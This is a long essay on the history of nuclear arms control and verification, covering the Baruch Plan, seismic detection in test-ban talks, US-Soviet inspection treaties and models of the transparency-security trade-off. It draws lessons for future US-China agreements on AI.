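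Rivals can often get round this problem by taking small steps together. If each has a hundred missiles, each can scrap ten, check that the other has done the same, and repeat, without risking much at any point. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to exchange. The United States had bombs, while the Soviet Union had secrets that it couldn't take back once inspectors had seen them. American know-how couldn't be taken back either once it was shared. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) acknowledges that any scheme of international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly.

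Everyone had accepted stages in principle. The UN resolution that created the Commission called for them, and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had jointly proposed the Commission. But they still needed to settle who would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. By late 1946 the United States wanted the Commission to decide, according to the account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Skobeltsyn expected any international control body to be American in practice, and a vote of ten to nothing is unlikely to have reassured him.

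An obvious compromise was for the United States to stop making bombs during the talks. Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, considered this in a memo discussed on the historical blog Nuclear Secrecy. Production continued, and *Pravda* made this its main complaint about the plan.

### What inspectors would have seen

International ownership was supposed to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be illegal, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owners intended. To find hidden plants, though, inspectors would have needed to travel freely around the Soviet Union, and Baruch's plan required the Soviet government to let them.

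Stalin had a strong reason to refuse the plan. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. American planners struggled to choose targets because they didn't know where the Soviet facilities were, and they could have learned the locations from an honest inspection report. Openness also threatened a government that controlled what its citizens could learn about the outside world.

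The United States had less to lose from openness than the Soviet Union did. In August 1945 it had published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. A rule that applied equally to both countries would therefore have hurt the Soviet Union much more. Political scientists call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled it formally.

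### Why historians think it failed

Baruch deserves some of the blame because he made the veto his central issue, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be war, and a Security Council veto couldn't stop other countries from fighting. There was also some room to bargain, since Gromyko said in February 1947 that inspectors' day-to-day decisions could be taken by majority vote in appropriate cases. A better negotiator might have conceded the veto on sanctions in return for something useful, but he would still have faced the dispute over which side had to act first.

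Mistrust also grew because the United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran in 1945 and 1946, and because a Soviet spy ring came to light. Wallace thought the United States could calm Soviet fears by recognising how its bases and bombers looked from Moscow. That might have improved the talks, but they would have succeeded only if Stalin was willing to do without a bomb.

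Stalin probably would not have given up building a bomb. He began his programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and Holloway's article for the Wilson Center treats the Soviet proposals mainly as a way to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

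American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to defend Western Europe. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating for propaganda.

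Soviet determination and American reluctance are hard to separate, because each government's behaviour gave the other a reason to refuse. Nobody offered Stalin early American disarmament in return for real inspection, so no one knows whether he would have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than were necessary to produce it, and that better policymaking alone would probably not have prevented it. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

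Neither government feared the race itself very much. Stalin doesn't seem to have worried much about the bomb's destructive power and thought he could catch up. Most American officials were looking no more than a decade ahead and expected to stay in front. Both governments knew what the bomb could do to a city, yet both preferred racing to a treaty they couldn't rely on. Governments that agree on how dangerous a technology is still won't hold back if each thinks it can manage the competition.

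### Which lessons need a runaway leader

Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons for AI more from how people made decisions in 1946 than from the outcome, since a single failure could easily have been due to chance. Several of these lessons depend on the size of the American lead. The fight over stages was so bitter because the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, while the Soviet Union would have to open itself to inspection at the beginning. The American monopoly also created the temptation to attack first and the fear that merely negotiating would weaken diplomatic leverage. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the few changes that might have made a deal possible.

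If the United States and China stay close in AI, they can make similar concessions at the same time. If one pulls far ahead, it will have reason to want controls in place before it gives anything up, as the United States did in 1946. The other will have reason to demand that the leader give up its advantage before controls begin, as the Soviet Union did. This favours negotiating early. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb project and begin talks before the weapon existed, but Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk.

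Other lessons would apply even between equals. Inspectors can expose secrets on both sides. Officials may bargain without basic facts about their own programmes, as Truman's did, or base a treaty on a technical safeguard that nobody has shown to work, as the consultants did with denaturing. More encouragingly, a radical idea can become official policy within months if the technology is frightening enough. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests a less ambitious goal, because targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single international monopoly. The example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch wanted.

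Even equality might help less with AI than it would have with the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can have fewer than its rival and still feel safe. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Two equal AI powers might therefore each worry that a small, hidden advance by the other would grow into a lead like the one America had in 1946.

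## The nuclear test ban and the science of detecting explosions

For ten years after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States kept asking for controls before any nuclear ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the two sides looked for a smaller first step and focused on nuclear testing. The public was already worried about fallout. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill.

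A test ban needed much less inspection than the Baruch Plan, because distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air or the sea. Underground tests are harder to detect. If the radioactive debris stays buried, the only evidence is ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause. In 1958 nobody knew how reliably seismologists could tell the two apart. This shared uncertainty was about whether cheating could be detected, not about how dangerous the weapons were.

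### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

Magnitude measures the size of the waves that an earthquake or explosion sends through the ground, corrected for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. Yield is the energy a bomb releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

Seismometers record magnitude, but governments care about yield, and the conversion depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, give the formulas that seismologists eventually worked out for the main American and Soviet test sites, where *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons:

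Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A magnitude of 4.75 therefore means about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts of 1958 relied on this difference, but background noise often hides the first movement. In the 1960s seismologists found a better test, based on the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which are strong in earthquakes and weak in explosions. In Nevada, an earthquake's surface waves were on average more than six times as large as those of an explosion whose deep waves were the same size.

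A country can also muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes its surroundings and shakes the ground hard. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking, so the waves are much weaker. Early theory predicted a signal up to 300 times smaller. According to a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, as reported in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and other rock would allow a factor of only 20 to 40. Building the cavity is hard even without having to keep it secret. In 1962 the US government planned one for a 100-ton explosion, at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

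### One explosion and 170 control posts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect tests before diplomats discussed a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that stopping tests was a political matter, but then accepted. The Soviet side assumed the scientists' meeting would lead to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists. The Americans, who wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, sent three junior diplomats to observe.

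The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with scientists from eight countries. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, and the distance at which it had been detected was in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the test programme, had announced that instruments picked up Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres.

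The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events. The Soviet experts estimated there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

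The experts agreed on Penney's plan and reported that an effective control system was "technically feasible". The next day, Eisenhower offered to open treaty talks and to stop testing for a year. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each rushed through a large series of tests before the talks began on 31 October, and then stopped for almost three years. Without the scientists' report, Eisenhower would have had little to counter the opposition to a ban from his own Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission.

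The experts had left open who could order an inspection. The Western side wanted an inspection for every suspicious event. The Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case and each member to have a veto.

### More data and less agreement

Shortly before it stopped testing, the United States exploded several bombs underground in Nevada, and the results reached Geneva in January 1959. The American seismologists said that the number of earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size was ten to fifteen times what the experts had assumed. If so, Penney's network would be reliable only above 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton test, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

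At the same time, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, developed the theory of decoupling at the suggestion of Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. If decoupling could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300, a country could hide a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would pay people to work out how to evade it. A government can't judge a monitoring system without asking how someone would cheat it, though the complaint is understandable. An American panel thought ten was a more realistic factor. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposes 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones.

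In November 1959 the scientists met again to settle what the Nevada data meant. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, uses the verbatim records to show how they failed. The Americans averaged all the readings and concluded that a one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and got 4.2. Because small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones, this difference of about half a unit meant that the network would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year of similar size or larger by the American estimate, compared with 3,000 by the Soviet one.

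Neither delegation was making things up. The formula that seismologists later adopted for Nevada gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, about halfway between the two delegations' figures. Some Soviet objections were weak, such as the complaint that the American seismographs weren't exactly the model specified in 1958, but the one about distance was serious. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans were instructed to exaggerate the difficulties, yet every scientist took his own country's side.

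The experts, who had agreed when they had data from only one explosion, disagreed once they had data from several. The new data affected how the burdens of a treaty would be divided. Each seismic event in the Soviet Union that could not be clearly identified as an earthquake was a reason for another inspection there, which the Soviet government would regard as a chance for espionage.

### Twenty inspections or three

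In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the limit a month later, on condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. It had never exploded a nuclear bomb underground, and didn't know that, because of the rock at its future test site, the limit would have held it to 2.5 kilotons while allowing the Americans up to 10. This is a real example of the veil of uncertainty, because the Soviet Union might well have refused the limit if it had known this.

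That left the inspections. The table gives the number that each side was prepared to accept on Soviet territory each year.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962-63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

Research explains part of the shift in the American position. From 1959 the US government spent heavily on seismology through Project Vela. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100. By 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 events a year that they could not identify.

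If inspectors pick three of a year's 12 unidentified events at random, and one of the 12 is a secret test, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If three are secret tests, which is closer to what a weapons programme would need, they have a 62% chance of finding at least one. With 100 unidentified events, the bottom of Romney's range, even 20 inspections would catch a single test only 20% of the time. The Soviet offer of three inspections was therefore worth much more by 1963 than it would have been in 1959, and three inspections might have seriously deterred a government afraid of exposure.

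Research also gave sceptics new arguments. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton bomb in salt in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan recorded it, which was encouraging for monitoring. But seismologists calculated that the explosion was about 130 kilometres underground, when it was really at 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake and nobody could have inspected it.

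The Soviet fear of espionage was an example of the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off played a role in virtually every superpower negotiation of the Cold War, and that most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The Soviet delegation distrusted even posts outside its own territory. In February 1959 it said it would have no confidence in internationally staffed stations in India, Sweden or Mexico, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*.

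American trust had suffered too. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union broke the halt in testing and began its largest test series yet, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. During the halt, American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like they were preparing to resume testing.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise. The Soviet Union said it would accept sealed automatic seismographs on its territory, an idea from a private meeting of three American and three Soviet scientists. The Americans thought they might need only seven of these "black boxes", and the Soviet Union would allow three. Talks ended in January 1963 without agreement on the number of boxes or the number of inspections. By then the number of inspections was probably no longer the main obstacle. Richards and Zavales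 think Kennedy could not have got a comprehensive ban through the Senate even if Khrushchev had agreed to a figure.

In July 1963 the three governments took ten days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no verification provisions, because each side could watch for such tests with its own instruments, known as national technical means. Kennedy promised the US military chiefs a large programme of underground tests to win their support. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, roughly one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

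The technical doubts turned out to be exaggerated. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, even without the Geneva network, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States wanted in 1963. If governments had built that network, it would have detected events ten times smaller than the standard required. The sceptics could not fairly have been expected to know this, because the best method of identifying explosions emerged only in 1963 and seismologists refined it with recordings of tests that a ban would have stopped. But their error shows that caution can be one-sided, since officials worried more about missing a Soviet test than about the weapons that both countries would develop without a ban.

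### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty was still stalled in the US Senate in the 1980s amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Differences in rock between the Soviet and American test sites explain much of the dispute. By the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who assumed Nevada rock would estimate its yield at roughly 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

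Private scientists helped break the impasse. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each other's countries' test sites. That summer American seismologists began recording at the first of three stations around the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped testing the year before and wanted to show that verification was no excuse for the United States to continue. The recordings confirmed that the region's rock carried seismic waves unusually well. The project also settled a political question that had been open since 1958, whether the Soviet Union would let Americans operate instruments on its soil.

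The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each team ran a cable into the ground close to the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gives the yield without assumptions about distant rock. Seismologists could then use the results to calibrate their formulas. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules, and the 150-kiloton treaty finally came into force. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as an example of rivals developing verification methods together, and suggests that the United States and China could do the same for AI.

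In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its members came from both blocs and from neutral countries. They held worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and agreed on matters such as data formats and how stations should report. Their mandate kept them from judging whether the system was good enough to verify a ban. The experts of 1958 had been drawn into that question, which seismology can't answer because it depends on how much risk of cheating a government will accept.

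### The 1996 treaty and the dispute with China

Negotiations on a full ban began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the main powers that tested nuclear weapons, except China, had stopped. The conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so India was able to block the final text. The UN General Assembly then adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by a vote on 10 September 1996, an unusual procedure that IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring network grew out of the Group of Scientific Experts' last trial and has 170 seismic stations, the same number negotiators discussed in 1960.

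The treaty still isn't in force because it needs ratification by all 44 listed countries that had nuclear technology in the 1990s. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, with nine of the 44 required ratifications still missing. The nine countries include China, the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network already operates, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practising an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd.

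In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

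The evidence for China's alleged 2020 nuclear test is a magnitude 2.75 tremor near the Lop Nur test site, which a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 450 miles away. China's tests in the 1990s had magnitudes of at least 4.9, with waves more than 100 times as large. The CTBTO's analysts found two tiny events twelve seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far below that, so the organisation said it couldn't determine their cause with confidence. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, said the mixture of waves was consistent with an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). However, the signal was weak and came from only one station, so it could also have been natural. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that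 satellite pictures were also inconclusive.

Dando estimated that such a tremor could come from an explosion of perhaps tens of tons, or a much larger one in a cavity. If the explosion looked like 20 tons but was muffled in a rock cavity, the National Academies' figures imply an actual yield of 400 to 800 tons. An explosion of that size could help China improve its weapon designs, while one under 100 tons would be useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield devices.

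The argument of 1959 therefore continues, but negotiators then worried about missing tests of 5 to 20 kilotons, and the doubt now concerns tests below half a kiloton. Better science has reduced what a country can gain by cheating, though some uncertainty remains. China has conducted only 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so open testing would probably teach Chinese designers more than American ones. That gives the United States a good reason to keep the ban even if it can't rule out small violations.

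Both governments could obtain better evidence. *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026) reported that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of muffled tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

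### Did the seismologists bring the governments together?

In 1992 the political scientists Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler proposed that epistemic communities can lead governments to cooperate on technical problems. These are networks of experts who share a view of what causes a problem, accept the same tests of evidence and favour similar policies. In their account, leaders who are unsure what to do turn to these experts, who bring their shared view into government. Adler used arms control as his example, arguing that American strategists and scientists developed the idea around 1960 and passed it to Soviet colleagues, which prepared the way for the missile treaties of the 1970s.

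By this definition, the seismologists of 1959 were not a community. They had the same recordings but no common standard for deciding which ones to count, and their conclusions divided by nationality. Their 1958 agreement was based on too little data to test whether they shared a standard. More encouragingly, within the American delegation, Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed it, presented the theory of decoupling together. They didn't share a policy, as Haas and Adler would require, but the theory was more believable because Bethe would have preferred the opposite finding.

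The Group of Scientific Experts fits the theory much better. Its members spent twenty years working out common procedures, and the treaty adopted much of what they built. But they did not determine when governments would agree. Seismology was good enough for a threshold ban by the late 1960s, yet a comprehensive treaty came only after Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War. Because of the group's shared expertise, negotiators had a working design ready once their governments wanted one.

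The science of detecting tests has also held up better than the political relations around it. In 2026 seismologists in Norway and at the CTBTO in Vienna said the data could not confirm or rule out the US charge against China, while Washington and Beijing each claimed to be certain. Contact between experts still depends on governments. China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studied underground tests, on spying charges since November 2024, according to his supporters and a US senator quoted in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026).

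Seismologists could argue about a physical signal that anyone with a good instrument could record, an advantage that AI researchers lack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control has relied on such measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does damage. American and Chinese experts who met to assess such a system would first have to agree on what to measure.

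## US-Soviet arms limits and the cost of letting inspectors in

The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. They again relied on monitoring from a distance, using satellites to photograph missile silos and submarine yards, and neither country had to let inspectors in.

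The United States and the Soviet Union took another fifteen years to agree to admit each other's inspectors to missile bases and factories. The delay is puzzling, because better checks would have let them avoid building many expensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the transparency-security trade-off, in which an inspector who can confirm that a country isn't cheating may also learn how to attack it.

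### What the treaties limited

SALT produced two agreements. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. Both governments worried about defences because a country that had them might attack first and then shoot down the few missiles the other side had left. The other side would therefore build more missiles to be sure that some got through. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

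Analysts could count silos in satellite images but couldn't tell how many warheads each missile carried. The United States began putting three warheads on some of its missiles in 1970, the Soviet Union followed a few years later, and SALT I did not prevent it.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and banned a whole class of missiles. Satellites couldn't keep track of these missiles, which were small and travelled on trucks, so each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Under its successor, New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, while covers hid the warheads' design.

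| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Missile launchers, frozen at existing levels | Satellites and other national technical means |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | The same |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, as well as satellites |
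| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, exchanges of data and satellites |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data and satellites |

### Who arms and who watches

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between two states. B may arm, and A may monitor it and respond. (Their appendix shows that similar results hold when both can arm and both can monitor.) The states play a series of rounds:

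1. A either acts against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. Acting could mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, and it is costly for both.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming in secret. The attempt may or may not succeed in that round.
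4. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and A has to offer B more from then on. If it doesn't, A may still detect the attempt. If A misses it, B can try again.

Without a deal, B arms whenever it can, and A either puts up with this or fights. In a deal, A gives B a larger share and B stays unarmed. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. When B admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

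The symbols have these meanings, with invented values to show how the condition works:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | How much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now | 0.9 |
| *λ* | The chance that B's attempt to arm succeeds in one round | 0.1 |
| *τ* | The chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded | 0.10 or 0.20 |
| *S* | What the two states together gain from the deal, compared with having none | 2 |
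| *k* | The cost to B of one attempt | 0.05 |
| *W* | What B gets once it has armed | 5.5 |
| *V* | What B gets if the deal collapses before it has armed | 0.5 |

The left-hand side is what B expects to lose by cheating. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of arming minus the cost of arming. *S* is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses *S* if A detects the attempt to arm, or if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows that B has armed.

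If A has a 10% chance of detecting an attempt in each round, B stands to lose 0.34 and gain 0.40, so it cheats and no deal is possible. At 20%, B stands to lose 0.50, and the deal holds. A deal becomes possible at about 14%. This threshold seems low because B would usually need many rounds to arm, and A gets a new chance to catch it in each. With 20% detection, B has only a 36% chance of arming before A notices.

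A needs much better monitoring if B can arm faster. If B's chance of success in each round were 30% instead of 10%, A would need a 60% chance of detecting each attempt. A also needs better monitoring if B has more to gain from arming. A limit of zero nuclear weapons requires more monitoring than a limit of a hundred because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none.

When A can't see enough from outside, B can admit inspectors and raise *τ*. But B must then worry about what else they learn. Coe and Vaynman add a second condition for a deal with inspections:

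1 + *δC* − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

Here *C* is what A would get from a conflict after inspecting B, and *V* is what B would get if it had expelled the inspectors but failed to arm. The right-hand side is the total value the two states have to share, now and in future, which is 10 in the example. A could use what it has learned to attack, and B could expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal has to be worth more to each state than its alternative, so the two alternatives together can't be worth more than the total.

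Suppose A would get 7.5 from a conflict without inspections. If inspectors learn only whether B is arming, *C* stays at 7.5 and the condition is easily met. If they also learn enough about B's defences to raise *C* to 8.5, a deal is still possible, but A has less to lose from a conflict and will offer B less to avoid one. The required chance of detecting each attempt therefore rises from 14% to 38%. If *C* rises above about 9.06, even perfect detection can't support a deal.

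If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states, A and B, could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. A might respond slowly and badly if B broke the deal, but it would do the same if B armed without one. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating doesn't explain why arms control is rare, since enough inspection would remove that fear. An explanation has to show why governments refuse the inspection.

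The risk of letting inspectors in depends on where the weapons are and what else is there. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few and often civilian. Turning that material into a bomb is quicker, resembles ordinary explosives testing and could happen at many military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran therefore provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI data centre may likewise hold commercial or military secrets alongside the chips an inspector would count.

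The model assumes that A doesn't know whether B is secretly arming, but that both know how fast B could arm, what the weapons would be worth and who would do well in a conflict. Rivals developing a new technology may not know any of this.

### Warships and airliners

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, the earliest from between the world wars. Under the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty called inspection of ship numbers and guns "clearly unnecessary". A navy might hide a small excess of tonnage, but that hardly mattered. The treaties held down naval competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan ended them.

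The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft and agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Britain and France knew that inspections could work, because Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain, which had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, didn't want France to find out that it was short of military supplies. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

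This is strong evidence for the theory. The same governments were negotiating over ships, armies and aircraft at the time, so a general lack of trust can't explain why they limited only ships. They also don't seem to have singled out weapons that favour the attacker, which theorists of the security dilemma recommended limiting. Coe and Vaynman searched the records for signs of this and found little. Each country tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

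### Inspectors at Saddam's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though its leader, Saddam Hussein, planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But he kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

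Coe and Vaynman draw on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work but were also his homes. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security.

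Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had some reason to, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But an innocent government that feared its enemies would also have kept inspectors out of its leader's private quarters, so the refusals were weaker evidence than the officials thought.

The case also shows that having a neutral body inspect a country and report only whether it is complying may not prevent spying. The UN inspectors were supposed to be that body, but the CIA infiltrated their operation.

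Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up fully and avoided war. This is harder to accept, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and a clean inspection report might not have saved him. They also argue that thorough inspection was practical, because the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, managed it at modest cost. But the group worked under an American occupation, which no government would accept as a condition of a deal.

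### Silos, satellites and a cereal factory

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide anything but would also expose more American secrets, and it compared what each side would learn by accident. The Soviet Union did accept inspectors in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, because it had no military secrets to protect on that continent.

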